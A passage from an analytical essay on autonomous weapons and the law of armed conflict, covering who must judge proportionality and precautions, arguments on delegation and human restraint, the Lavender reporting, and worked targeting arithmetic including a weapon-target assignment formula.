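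Jensen is closer to the ICRC on accountability than the rest of the argument suggests. He reads "those who plan or decide" broadly enough to include the commanders who send the weapon into battle and the people who develop, review and approve it, so he too places the duties on human beings. But the ICRC holds that these people must make the judgement themselves, while Jensen holds that they must make sure it is made well, whether by a person or a machine.

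A garage owner who must have a car's brakes checked can leave the work to a mechanic or a test rig, but a juror cannot send a substitute to reach the verdict. Article 57 does not specify which kind of duty it creates, and it may create both. Verifying that a vehicle is a launcher resembles checking the brakes, because the point is to get a correct answer. The duty to "refrain from deciding to launch" an excessive attack resembles the juror's, because it regulates the decision itself. On that reading, the officer could let a sensor identify the launcher, but would still have to judge personally whether the likely deaths in the market were excessive.

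### Making the judgement before launch

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) accept that the law calls for subjective judgements, and they doubt that machines will make them in the foreseeable future. They argue that people can make these judgements in advance. A designer or an officer considers the relevant circumstances, decides how much civilian harm would be acceptable for a type of target, and expresses that limit as a number. The weapon estimates the harm from each possible strike and does not fire if the estimate exceeds the limit.

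In their account, the decisive moment is when a commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander must know its range, its blast radius and the values people have built into it. If those values do not suit the place and the stage of the war, the commander must change them or not use the weapon.

They suggest that in intense fighting, a limit of one civilian death per enemy tank would generally be reasonable. A commander who thinks that no tank is worth a civilian life at that point in the war would not use a weapon with that limit built in. A more advanced weapon might raise its own limit when it found a concentration of tanks, or change the limit depending on whether a tank was driving towards or away from the front. People would have approved these adjustments in advance.

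The number can go out of date, however. Take the small munition with a 0.7 chance of destroying the launcher, and a target weight V of 10. The expected benefit is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so an officer who used only this arithmetic would set the limit at 7 expected deaths. An hour after launch, headquarters cancels Thursday's flight and V falls to 3. This reduces the expected benefit to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, but the weapon's limit is still 7. If it finds the launcher on a crowded day, with 5 expected deaths, it will strike, although the officer would no longer approve. Even if its sensors worked perfectly, they could not detect the decision at headquarters that lowered the target's value.

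Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the longer it has been since a person last set the weapon's values, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. A data link would let someone lower the limit in flight, and a very low limit would leave a margin for error. The ICRC adds that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions.

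In practice the two positions are close. Both require a person to judge before launch, and both become stricter the longer the weapon stays active. They still differ on whether a preset limit can express a judgement of proportionality. The ICRC maintains that no quantitative formula can entirely replace the judgement of what counts as a military objective, and the same reasoning seems to apply to proportionality. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that proportionality has always left commanders a broad margin, so the preset limit only has to be reasonable.

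A preset limit is hardest to defend where humanity and military necessity conflict. Waiting for the market to close protects the shoppers but may endanger the aircrew on Thursday's flight. No rule fixes how much danger to one group justifies how much danger to the other, so whoever sets the limit must decide in advance, for the situations they imagine. If an ambulance then stops beside the launcher to collect a wounded shopper, the weapon may count two more civilians and strike, where a person might see a reason to wait ten minutes. This is a good argument for leaving valuations to people, but it does little to show that a person must also identify the vehicle.

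It is disputed whether military necessity adds anything to the specific rules, and so whether anyone must also judge it. Schmitt and Thurnher maintain that it adds nothing, in which case the law does not require a person or a machine to judge it as a separate question in each case. On the ICRC's broader view, whoever sets the weapon's limits would also have to ask whether less force would be enough.

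### Does a weapon decide anything?

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, starts from the treaty's definition of an attack as an act of violence. Wood argues that only an agent can act, and that an autonomous weapon is not an agent because it merely "executes processes" on someone's behalf. On this view, the attacker is always the person who deploys the weapon, not the weapon itself, and what the weapon does once deployed is no different in principle from a missile following its programme. Wood extends this argument to weapons that use machine learning. They may be harder to predict, but he denies that they make decisions.

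Wood directs the argument mainly at critics who believe that autonomous weapons inevitably breach the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the soldiers inside, and assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise and shoot the soldiers, but would probably also shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

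A critic might say the drone targets those civilians, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally. Wood replies that a person attacks the command centre in both cases, and that fewer civilians die if they choose the drone. Using the bomb would then be illegal unless the force had a pressing need to save the drone for another mission.

That reply depends on treating the whole operation as one attack on the building. If each strike is a separate attack, as the ICRC maintains, shooting a cleaner with a mop is much harder to describe as an attack on a command centre.

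Wood's claim about agency does not answer the ICRC's case against delegation, because the ICRC starts from nearly the same premise. In its paper, the ICRC objects to some proponents' talk of weapons making decisions, on the grounds that the decision to attack "is always made by a human". Wood and the ICRC draw different standards from this premise, which cannot show which one is correct. The ICRC concludes that the person must have judged every possible strike to be lawful, while Wood asks whether the person understood the weapon well enough to know that it was predictable enough for the mission.

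His argument exposes a difficulty in the ICRC's wording. If a weapon can never decide anything, nobody can delegate a decision to it, and a rule against doing so would forbid something impossible. But "decide" can mean either to make a judgement or merely to settle an outcome, and separating the two senses removes the difficulty. An officer who tosses a coin to choose between two launchers has left the choice to the coin, although a coin is not an agent and can't be held responsible. A loitering munition can settle which launcher to hit, and when, in the same sense. The officer is still the attacker, but no person has considered that particular strike.

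The same premise is a problem for Jensen, who wants the weapon's own analysis to count as the analysis that Article 57 requires. If the weapon only executes a process, it cannot expect or anticipate anything in the legal sense, and the duty falls on the person who launched it. A defender of autonomous weapons therefore cannot easily use both arguments. Wood acknowledges in a note that the full case for his view needs more legal and philosophical analysis than the article provides.

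### A duty to exercise discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, look for an answer in administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers. Many people intuitively object to letting machines decide to use lethal force, but Lieblich and Benvenisti find the usual explanations for this unsatisfying. One camp in the debate focuses on results and would welcome any weapon that protected civilians better, while the other would prohibit autonomous weapons even if the results were good.

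Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that modern warfare is an exercise of executive power by states over individuals, so it should be subject to basic principles of administrative law, chiefly the duty to exercise discretion properly. An authority with the power to decide individual cases has to consider those cases. In Lieblich and Benvenisti's view, a state that uses an autonomous weapon fails to do this because it binds its discretion in advance. This is wrong even if the weapon's decisions are accurate, just as a benefits office would be wrong to reject applications unread even if every rejection turned out to be correct.

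Administrative law allows general rules, however. In the British Oxygen case of 1970, a British ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the ministry's refusal to give it a grant for them, holding that an authority may follow a firm policy as long as it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Applied to weapons, this would mean that a state may decide a great deal in advance if someone can still respond to what it did not foresee.

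Standing orders pass that test. "Fire on any vehicle that drives through the roadblock" is a general rule, but a soldier who sees children in the car can hold fire, and must disobey an order that is manifestly unlawful. Even a cruise missile with a range of 2,000 miles is easy to accommodate, because the state exercised its discretion when somebody considered that particular target before firing. The missile becomes a problem only if circumstances are likely to change during the flight and nobody can redirect it.

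Mines are much harder to reconcile with the argument. Whoever lays a mine decides in advance to use force, and no person assesses the vehicle that sets it off. If a duty to exercise discretion already governed warfare, every such mine would be unlawful. But many states have accepted rules that allow anti-vehicle mines, and the 1996 mines protocol addresses the danger through measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. The 1997 treaty bans only mines designed for a person to trigger.

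That difference gives Lieblich and Benvenisti some support, since their argument is about power over individuals. But according to the ICRC, states banned anti-personnel mines because of their indiscriminate effects. A 1907 rule comes closer to a duty of discretion, because it limits how long a decision made in advance can cause explosions. It requires unanchored naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.

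The analogy with administration also fits some conflicts better than others. An army that occupies a town governs its people much as a civil authority would, but an army shelling enemy positions across a front line does not govern the soldiers there. The shoppers beside the launcher fall in between, because the attacker has no authority over them but can foresee that its force will reach them. The treaty already requires constant care to spare them. Lieblich and Benvenisti offer a good reason to read that duty as requiring a person to be able to respond to new facts, but the law on mines makes it hard to argue that states have already accepted such a requirement.

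### What states have agreed

Governments have debated autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In 2019 its member states affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that accountability cannot pass to machines. The treaty's expert group agreed that year that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. In 2022, the ICRC reports, 70 states declared that human beings must exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" over the use of weapons.

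These statements do not specify who must judge, what they must judge or how long before the strike they must do it. A government that considers human judgement at the programming and launch stages sufficient can accept them, and so can one that wants a person to approve each target.

Jensen reports that Greece and Germany think the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. Britain prefers to build in control throughout a weapon's life, from development to use, and considers direct human involvement in every action sometimes impractical or undesirable. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". In the American view, human control can be a useful way to apply the law, but the law does not require it for its own sake.

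The choice is therefore wider than whether to keep a human involved. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a report for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, sets out to identify what type and degree of human–machine interaction the law requires. It covers the rules on weapons and methods of warfare, the rules on legal reviews and legal advice, and the frameworks for holding states and individuals responsible. Each of these may require different people to make different judgements.

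The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, which is one reason it wants a new treaty. This disagreement makes it hard to argue that the law already forbids all delegation. It only partly supports Jensen, because a state that claims the freedom to do whatever no rule prohibits must still comply with Article 57. The best-supported reading is that a person must judge, before activation, whether the strikes that could foreseeably follow would be lawful. There is much less support for requiring a person to approve each strike separately, or for letting a machine's assessment replace the person's judgement altogether.

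Even the ICRC's case against delegation concerns only whether attacks are lawful. Suppose an officer has properly judged that destroying any of three launchers in empty hills would be lawful at any hour tonight. A loitering munition could then choose the launcher and the hour without making any legal judgement for the officer. It might pick the least important launcher, or strike too early and alert the enemy to a larger operation. As Shany stresses, the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. It therefore leaves the armed force to decide whether it can accept such mistakes.

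## Deciding whether to attack

The law never requires armed forces to attack a lawful target, so they attack fewer targets than it allows. They leave some alone because they lack ammunition or time, and others because someone decides against the attack. A force that delegates this decision to a machine must either design the machine to decline attacks that a person would have decided against, or accept that those attacks may go ahead.

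### Reasons to spare the launcher

Even if the commander could lawfully attack the launcher beside the market with the small munition, there may be good reasons not to. A drone may be following the launcher in the hope of finding the depot where it collects new missiles. Ceasefire talks may open tonight, and a strike near a crowded market could wreck them. Headquarters may have cancelled Thursday's flight, so no aircraft needs protecting. Or the commander may have only two small munitions left and need them for a more dangerous launcher further north.

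In the drone example, with the target weight V at 10, the small munition's 0.7 chance of success gives an expected benefit of 7, and subtracting one expected death leaves 6. Suppose that following the launcher gives a 0.4 chance of finding the depot, and that destroying the depot would be worth 20 after subtracting the expected deaths there. Following the launcher is then worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the commander does better to follow it than to attack it, even though the attack would be proportionate.

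Staff could turn most of these reasons into rules before a weapon is launched.

| Reason to spare the launcher | Rule that staff could write beforehand | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A drone is following it | Do not strike vehicles on the watch list | Somebody lists the launcher, and the weapon receives the list |
| Talks open tonight | No strikes in the town after 6 p.m. | Headquarters learns of the talks before launch or can still reach the weapon |
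| No aircraft will fly | Strike only while a flight is scheduled | The weapon has the current flight schedule |
| Few munitions are left | Strike only the most dangerous type of launcher | The sensors can tell the types apart |
| The crew is digging shoppers out of a collapsed building | None, unless somebody imagined this case | A person sees what is happening and can stop the attack |

The first four rules need up-to-date information, and a data link could supply much of it. The rule about the talks also requires somebody to judge how much a strike would damage them and how much they are worth. An officer can make that judgement in the afternoon and send the weapon a ban. In that case a person has decided whether to attack, and the weapon only carries out the decision.

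The collapsed building is a harder case. The crew have not surrendered, the launcher is still a military objective, and the expected harm might not be excessive in law. Many officers would still hold their fire. Staff who foresaw this case could write a rule for it, but they would not foresee every case. Moral reasons can be as easy to write into rules as military ones, as a ban on strikes within 200 metres of a school shows, and the reasons that rules omit are mostly those nobody foresaw.

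### A machine that never breaks the law

Two Israeli law professors, Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, argue that war would lose something valuable even if machines obeyed the law perfectly. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could apply every rule, including the proportionality rule, at least as well as soldiers, which sets aside the usual worries about mistaken targets.

In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as setting a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. The harm armies actually do can be much lower, because soldiers and commanders hold back out of compassion, for political reasons such as making reconciliation easier after the war, or for no apparent reason. They consider this gap essential to making war more humane. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it finds would close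 the gap. If an army may lawfully attack 100 launchers and its officers choose to attack 60, such weapons would raise the number to 100 without any change in the law.

Shany and Shereshevsky's other argument concerns the possibility of choosing not to attack. A person controlling a weapon might still call off the attack, even on a whim. Once a fully autonomous weapon is on its way, they argue, neither the officer who sent it nor the enemy soldier in its path can reasonably believe that the attack might not happen. They connect this to human dignity through the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous person is partly the author of their own life. On this view, the attacker needs to be able to step out of the role of soldier, and the target needs to be able to hope that the attacker will.

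Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that a person should be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement. Existing treaties on armed conflict contain no such rule, so they look for support in the principle of humanity and in human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, stated in its General Comment 36 that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that states may not accept this reasoning. The ICRC's guidance on sparing enemy fighters met a hostile reception, which shows the risk of deriving new duties from general principles.

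They also concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, this could outweigh the loss of choice. They accept that a weapon that sometimes held back where the law allowed force would weaken their argument, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. They want a state to make a strong case, preferably during weapons review, that an autonomous weapon would improve compliance with the law enough to make up for the loss of choice.

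The argument about the amount of force depends on how people program the weapons and how many they buy. A loitering munition with one warhead can destroy only one launcher, however many it finds. The danger is greater when an army has thousands of such munitions and a standing order to use them.

The argument about choice is harder to assess. A weapon could be programmed to call off one strike in twenty at random. Its targets would have a better chance of being spared than a determined gunner would give them, but hardly anyone would say that this had restored their dignity, so the possibility of being spared cannot be all that matters. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that a whim, unlike a random number, at least belongs to a person. But then the value lies in one human being's ability to respond to another, and the argument is strongest where the attacker can see whom they are about to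 kill.

### Soldiers who did not shoot

The best-known examples come from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) by the American philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected soldiers' accounts of enemies they could lawfully have killed. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held his fire because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at fascists, and a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

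Robert Graves had a similar experience in the First World War, when he looked through the telescopic sight of his rifle and saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. Graves had the choice that Shany and Shereshevsky value, but his decision not to shoot did not save the soldier.

Walzer thinks the refusals reveal something basic about the rules of war, because recognising a person's right to life means seeing a fellow creature whose life is worth as much as one's own. He does not say that the law protected these soldiers.

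The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus turned this into an objection to autonomous weapons, which he calls the Argument from Human Agency. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, Leveringhaus (2022) separates two choices. An officer makes a "macro-choice" when programming a weapon to attack a category of target, such as enemy soldiers. The weapon then makes a "micro-choice" of one soldier over another. Leveringhaus doubts that the micro-choice violates anyone's dignity, since a mortar shell also kills whichever soldiers happen to be where it lands. He is troubled that an autonomous weapon will carry out its programming and nobody can revise the decision to kill, whereas a soldier can refuse an order at the last moment.

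One objection is that enemy soldiers have no right not to be attacked, so it may seem odd to regret that a machine never spares them. Leveringhaus answers that killing can be permissible and still undesirable, especially when the victims have done nothing except serve in an army. Another objection is that technology has already removed most opportunities for mercy. NATO's pilots over Kosovo, for example, bombed from 15,000 feet and never saw the people they killed. Leveringhaus replies that a pilot still has to decide to release the bomb. He accepts that a weapon may be nearly as troubling as an autonomous one if a person has almost no chance to override it.

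The remaining objection is that fewer deaths might be worth the loss of human agency. Leveringhaus agrees that they might, because his argument only raises the standard that autonomous weapons must meet. He does not claim that the dead soldier had a right to a human decision. He also thinks armed forces are more likely to use such weapons against tanks, radars and submarines than against individual people, because machines cannot reliably tell who is a combatant.

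How much the argument matters for the launcher depends on whether the crew are inside. If the vehicle is empty, the only people involved are the shoppers, whom the law already protects. If the crew are asleep inside, the attack will kill them, even though the target profile describes only a vehicle. An officer watching through a drone's camera could see them climb in, but a weapon that matches only the vehicle's shape would not distinguish between the two situations.

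### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser objected in 2015 that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They describe a soldier who fights in a just war because he hates the enemy's race. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even though he attacks only legitimate targets. Most people would also be uneasy about sending a sociopath who followed every rule, because the reasons against killing would mean nothing to him. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath in this respect.

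They also argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of instructions. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a blog post about their paper, quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who held that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. The crew at the collapsed building is such a case. But the post points out that programmers do not have to write out every principle, because machine learning can extract patterns of judgement from examples. Modern AI systems largely work this way, so the claim that nobody can write the list is now a weak reason to think that machines cannot imitate moral judgement, though they may still not act for reasons.

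Another question in the blog post is whether acting for reasons should matter more than results. Suppose a conscientious soldier attacks the wrong targets 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads what he sees, while a machine with no moral understanding does so 5 per cent of the time. In 100 attacks, the machine would make 15 fewer mistakes. It is hard to tell the people who would die from the soldier's extra mistakes that his better reasons justify using him.

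Purves and colleagues accept that results can outweigh their objection. They also accept the awkward consequence that the objection would apply to an advanced landmine that exploded only under enemy soldiers, but not to an ordinary mine, which explodes under anyone. This is because the advanced mine would in effect choose its victims without acting for the right reasons. They still think the advanced mine could be better overall.

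Two of them later looked for a reason that concerned the target more directly. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who can understand the value of a life. If so, an army could not pass the privilege of attacking them on to a machine. But soldiers never negotiate such an agreement, and it is not obvious why they would accept death from an unseen artillery battery but not from a loitering munition.

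### What people do under fear and anger

All these arguments compare the machine with a soldier who can reflect and hold back. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks such soldiers are too rare to support a case against autonomous weapons. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he shares Wood's view that autonomous weapons only execute their programming, so a human has always made the decision to kill. That view answers part of the objection about right reasons, since an officer may have excellent reasons for sending the weapon. But the officer cannot have had reasons about a situation that nobody foresaw.

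Heller then argues that compassion cannot prevent an attack on someone whom the attacker has mistaken for an enemy. He cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion also has little influence on crews who fire rockets at targets 50 miles away. And mercy towards enemy soldiers is not always good. Walzer tells of British soldiers at Anzio, in Italy, who saw a German soldier enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant objected that the man would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that an army whose soldiers often refused to kill would lose, which would be bad if it was defending its country against aggression.

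He also argues that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law permits it, so compassionate refusals are too rare to matter much. The figure comes from statistics on how many American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy. It is a poor measure of restraint because a soldier who fired once and held back ten times would still count as having fired.

Heller's evidence on fear and exhaustion is more substantial. In one study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In a realistic shooting exercise, American infantry under high stress shot at more targets, whether friend or foe. In another experiment, researchers made police officers anxious and asked them to decide whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. The officers' error rate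 nearly doubled, to almost 20 per cent.

Most of these experiments measured whether people recognised the right target, not whether they used more force than they needed against a lawful one. Research on anger is more relevant to that second question. Heller cites a finding that angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit or kick non-combatants and to damage property unnecessarily. A 2006 survey of soldiers in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General suggests something similar. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes the number of war crimes that the troops admitted or had observed as "staggering". The roboticist Ronald Arkin relies mainly on this survey when he argues that a machine need only behave better than the average soldier.

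Heller discounts compassion because most modern warfare takes place at a distance, but distance also makes the evidence about fear less relevant. An officer deciding from a headquarters 200 miles away whether to strike the launcher may be tired, or angry about yesterday's losses, but is unlikely to panic and is probably calmer than the infantry in the experiments. The evidence therefore supports keeping frightened people out of such decisions more than it supports excluding people altogether.

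Heller's answer is that people should make the important decisions when they certify and activate a weapon, because they have time then and are away from the fighting. This suits the first four rows of the table, where staff can think carefully about the talks or the flight. It does not help with the last row, because the people who have time to think are not yet looking at the market.

### Restraint as a stricter rule

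To reduce lawful but needless attacks, programmers could give the weapon a rule stricter than the law. For example, they could allow it to strike a launcher only while the launcher's radar is transmitting. Suppose an army may lawfully attack 100 launchers, 40 of which are not transmitting. If human officers spared 10 out of pity or prudence, they would attack 90, while weapons following the rule would attack 60. In this hypothetical case, the stricter rule reduces force more than human restraint does.

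Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that such a weapon would weaken their argument about the amount of force. Their argument about choice is less affected, because programmers would have scripted the weapon's restraint too. But it would be strange for the crews of the 30 extra launchers to prefer a human attacker who might have changed their mind.

The rule has military disadvantages. It would spare a launcher whose radar is off, even if that launcher was going to shoot down an aircraft later. An enemy who worked out the rule could also exploit it by keeping radars off until the last moment. Human mercy is harder to exploit because it is harder to predict. Orwell, for example, chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran, but an army could not have relied on such mercy to protect its messengers by sending them out half-dressed.

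A written rule is also easier to abolish than human reluctance. A government that wanted a thousand gunners to overcome their reluctance would have to persuade or threaten each of them, and some would still refuse, but it might need only one software update to remove a restriction from a thousand munitions. Purves and colleagues raise a related worry that a machine without moral judgement could not resist immoral orders. Heller replies that engineers could make a weapon reject orders to attack anything it identified as civilian. He cites Arkin's proposal to store the laws of war in the weapon's long-term memory, so that changing them would require special permission from two people.

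Engineers could protect stricter rules with the same lock, but its purpose would be less clear. No commander has the authority to permit an attack on civilians, so it makes sense to prevent commanders from changing the rule against it. But a commander may have good reasons to drop a restriction that goes beyond the law, for instance if a silent launcher is about to threaten a rescue flight. The lock would have to let somebody senior enough drop the restriction, and whether it held would then depend on that person.

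### When approval becomes a formality

A decision-support system seems to avoid these difficulties because a person approves each attack, and Shany and Shereshevsky accept such systems for this reason. Their argument requires only that the person can refuse, even when under pressure or strongly inclined to trust the software. They point out that courts hold soldiers responsible for crimes committed under heavy social pressure, which assumes that the soldiers still had a choice.

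That standard is too low for deciding whether an attack is worthwhile. An officer who sees only coordinates, a label and an approval button can refuse, but has no basis for doing so. The drone unit, the diplomats and the people who plan flights know the reasons to spare the launcher. Finding out those reasons takes time, and officers have little of it when targets arrive quickly.

Suppose two officers each spend ten hours a day reviewing targets, for a total of 1,200 minutes. Checking that a target is lawful takes ten minutes, and finding out whether attacking it makes sense takes another twenty, so they can fully review 40 targets a day. If software sends them 100, they have 12 minutes for each, which leaves only two minutes after the legal check to consider whether the attack is a good idea. At 600 targets a day, they have two minutes per target for both questions. The officers run out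 of time to consider whether to attack well before they run out of time for the legal check, yet the records would still show that a person had approved every strike.

Israel's operations in Gaza are the best-documented example of this pressure. Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said later that year that it used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year. During the May 2021 war, he said, it produced 100 a day with the help of AI and attacked about half of them.

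In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. The officers described a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

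The Israeli military disputed this account. In a reply published by *The Guardian*, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that the database was a list of people whom forces could attack. It also denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the legal definition and further restrictions. In June 2024 it published a description of how it used AI tools to process intelligence when identifying targets.

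Both sides agree that software helped to find targets and that people approved them, but they disagree about what the software produced and how carefully people checked it. The directives describe what analysts were supposed to do, so they are compatible with the officers' recollections of what they did if analysts did not follow them. Six anonymous witnesses cannot establish how common that was.

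The officers in Abraham's account also said that in earlier wars the army had used its procedure for killing individuals at home only against senior commanders. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they said, it extended the procedure to every member of the group's military wing, whatever their rank. If they are right, people closed much of the gap between what the army could attack and what it did attack by changing its policy, and the software supplied the names. Shany and Shereshevsky feared that autonomous weapons would close this gap, but it can also close when a human approves every strike.

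The software's role in the number of civilian deaths is still uncertain. Shany and Shereshevsky list other possible causes, including anger and a desire for revenge, loose interpretations of the law, and the presence of militants among civilians in a dense city. They consider it equally possible that the systems' speed or inaccuracy made matters worse, or that the systems distanced people from the consequences.

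American forces also used AI tools in their campaign against Iran in 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that these tools let his forces sift large amounts of data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. That assurance rules out a fully autonomous process, but it does not establish how long each person had to decide or whether they could see any reason to refuse.

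An armed force could answer those questions from its own records by counting how often reviewers reject a proposed target and noting why. The reasons are more informative than the rate, because a low rate may simply mean that the software is good. If reviewers reject targets only because they are unlawful, and never because a drone is following them or talks are about to begin, the reviewers are probably only checking the law, and nobody at that stage is deciding whether to attack.

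## Deciding how to attack

A commander who decides to act against the launcher may not need to destroy it. To get Thursday's transport aircraft past the town, the commander only needs to stop the launcher from firing for about an hour. That would contribute almost nothing to wearing down the enemy's air defences over the coming month. The choice of method therefore begins with the effect the commander wants. If the order is simply "destroy the launcher", the staff will probably never consider jamming.

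### From the desired effect to a weapon

Once the staff know what effect they need, weaponeers estimate each weapon's chance of producing it by multiplying the chances that each step succeeds. Suppose the small munition has a 0.95 chance of arriving in working order, a 0.9 chance of hitting the launcher if it arrives, and a 0.82 chance of disabling the launcher if it hits. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.82, or about 0.7, provided the launcher is where the last report put it. If there is a 0.8 chance of that, the overall chance falls to 0.56, and the munition may explode next to the market without disabling the launcher.

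Staff can also vary how they use a weapon. A fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is in the ground reduces the spread of fragments. Moving the aim point away from the stalls, to the far side of the launcher, protects some shoppers but makes a near miss less damaging to the vehicle. The same bomb therefore gives staff several options, each with its own chance of success and expected harm.

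American forces estimate that harm using a five-level method, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out in a 2012 instruction. Analysts first look for homes, hospitals and other civilian objects within set distances of the target. If they find any, they examine particular munitions, and then particular fuses and directions of attack. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level, using figures for how many people usually occupy a type of building by day or by night. If the estimate is high, a more senior commander makes the decision.

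The method does not account for malfunctioning weapons or unexpected passers-by. These gaps matter more at an open-air market than at an office block, because the size of a market crowd depends on the weather and the day of the week. The figure of six expected deaths from the bomb could easily be three or twelve.

### The duty to choose the less harmful method

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) of the Protocol requires attackers to take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack". Means are weapons, and methods are ways of using them. The duty applies even when the expected harm would be proportionate, so a commander who could lawfully accept six civilian deaths must still look for a way to cause fewer.

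The treaty does not specify how much military success the commander must give up to save those lives. Britain and several other states interpret "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. If the small munition had a 0.89 chance of success and the bomb a 0.9 chance, hardly anyone could defend choosing the bomb. If the chances were 0.7 and 0.9 respectively, competent lawyers could disagree, and their answer would depend partly on what the launcher could do if it survived.

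Under Article 57(3), the rule on choosing between objectives that offer a similar advantage, the commander must also consider targets other than the launcher. Many launchers depend on a separate radar vehicle to guide their missiles. If the radar is in a field three kilometres outside the town, and destroying it would make the route equally safe on Thursday, the commander has to attack the radar instead of the launcher. A loitering munition whose target profile describes only launchers cannot make that substitution, and neither can software that compares only ways of hitting the launcher.

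### The weapon-target assignment problem

The choice becomes harder when several targets compete for the same weapons. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and the economist Alan Manne published an early version in 1958. Each target j has a value Vⱼ, and weapon i has a chance pᵢⱼ of destroying it. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it does not. The best assignment leaves the least expected value undestroyed:

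minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ), where Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every weapon i.

For each target, the product Πᵢ multiplies the chances that each weapon sent against it fails, which gives the target's chance of surviving. The condition at the end prevents the program from sending one weapon to two targets.

Suppose the commander has two small munitions, each with a 0.7 chance of success. The launcher beside the market has a value of 10, and a more dangerous launcher in empty hills to the north has a value of 30. Sending one munition to each leaves an expected surviving target value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 12. Sending both north leaves 10 + 0.09 × 30 = 12.7, so by the formula, sending one to each is better.

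This version of the formula does not include civilians. If the programmer adds 1 for the one expected death at the market, the first plan's total rises to 13 and sending both munitions north becomes the better plan, even though the weapons and launchers are the same. A staff officer who sees only the recommended assignment could not tell which version of the formula produced it.

The calculation also treats the weapons' failures as independent. That is reasonable for mechanical faults, but if the reported position of the northern launcher is wrong, both munitions will miss, and the real chance of failure is much higher than 0.09.

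For larger problems, software has an advantage over staff. Twenty weapons and twenty targets allow about 10²⁶ assignments, even if every weapon must be used. No known method can guarantee finding the best assignment quickly as the numbers grow, but good programs find nearly optimal ones fast enough to be useful, provided somebody supplies the values.

### Bomb, small munition or jamming

Jamming can be added to the earlier comparison of the bomb (0.9 chance of success, 6 expected civilian deaths) and the small munition (0.7 and 1) using the same kind of scoring. It has a 0.6 chance of keeping the launcher silent for the night, which counts here as full success, and it has no expected civilian deaths. Each method's score is its chance of success multiplied by the target weight V, minus its expected civilian deaths.

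| Target weight (V) | Bomb (0.9V − 6) | Small munition (0.7V − 1) | Jamming (0.6V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | **3** |
| 15 | 7.5 | **9.5** | 9 |
| 30 | **21** | 20 | 18 |

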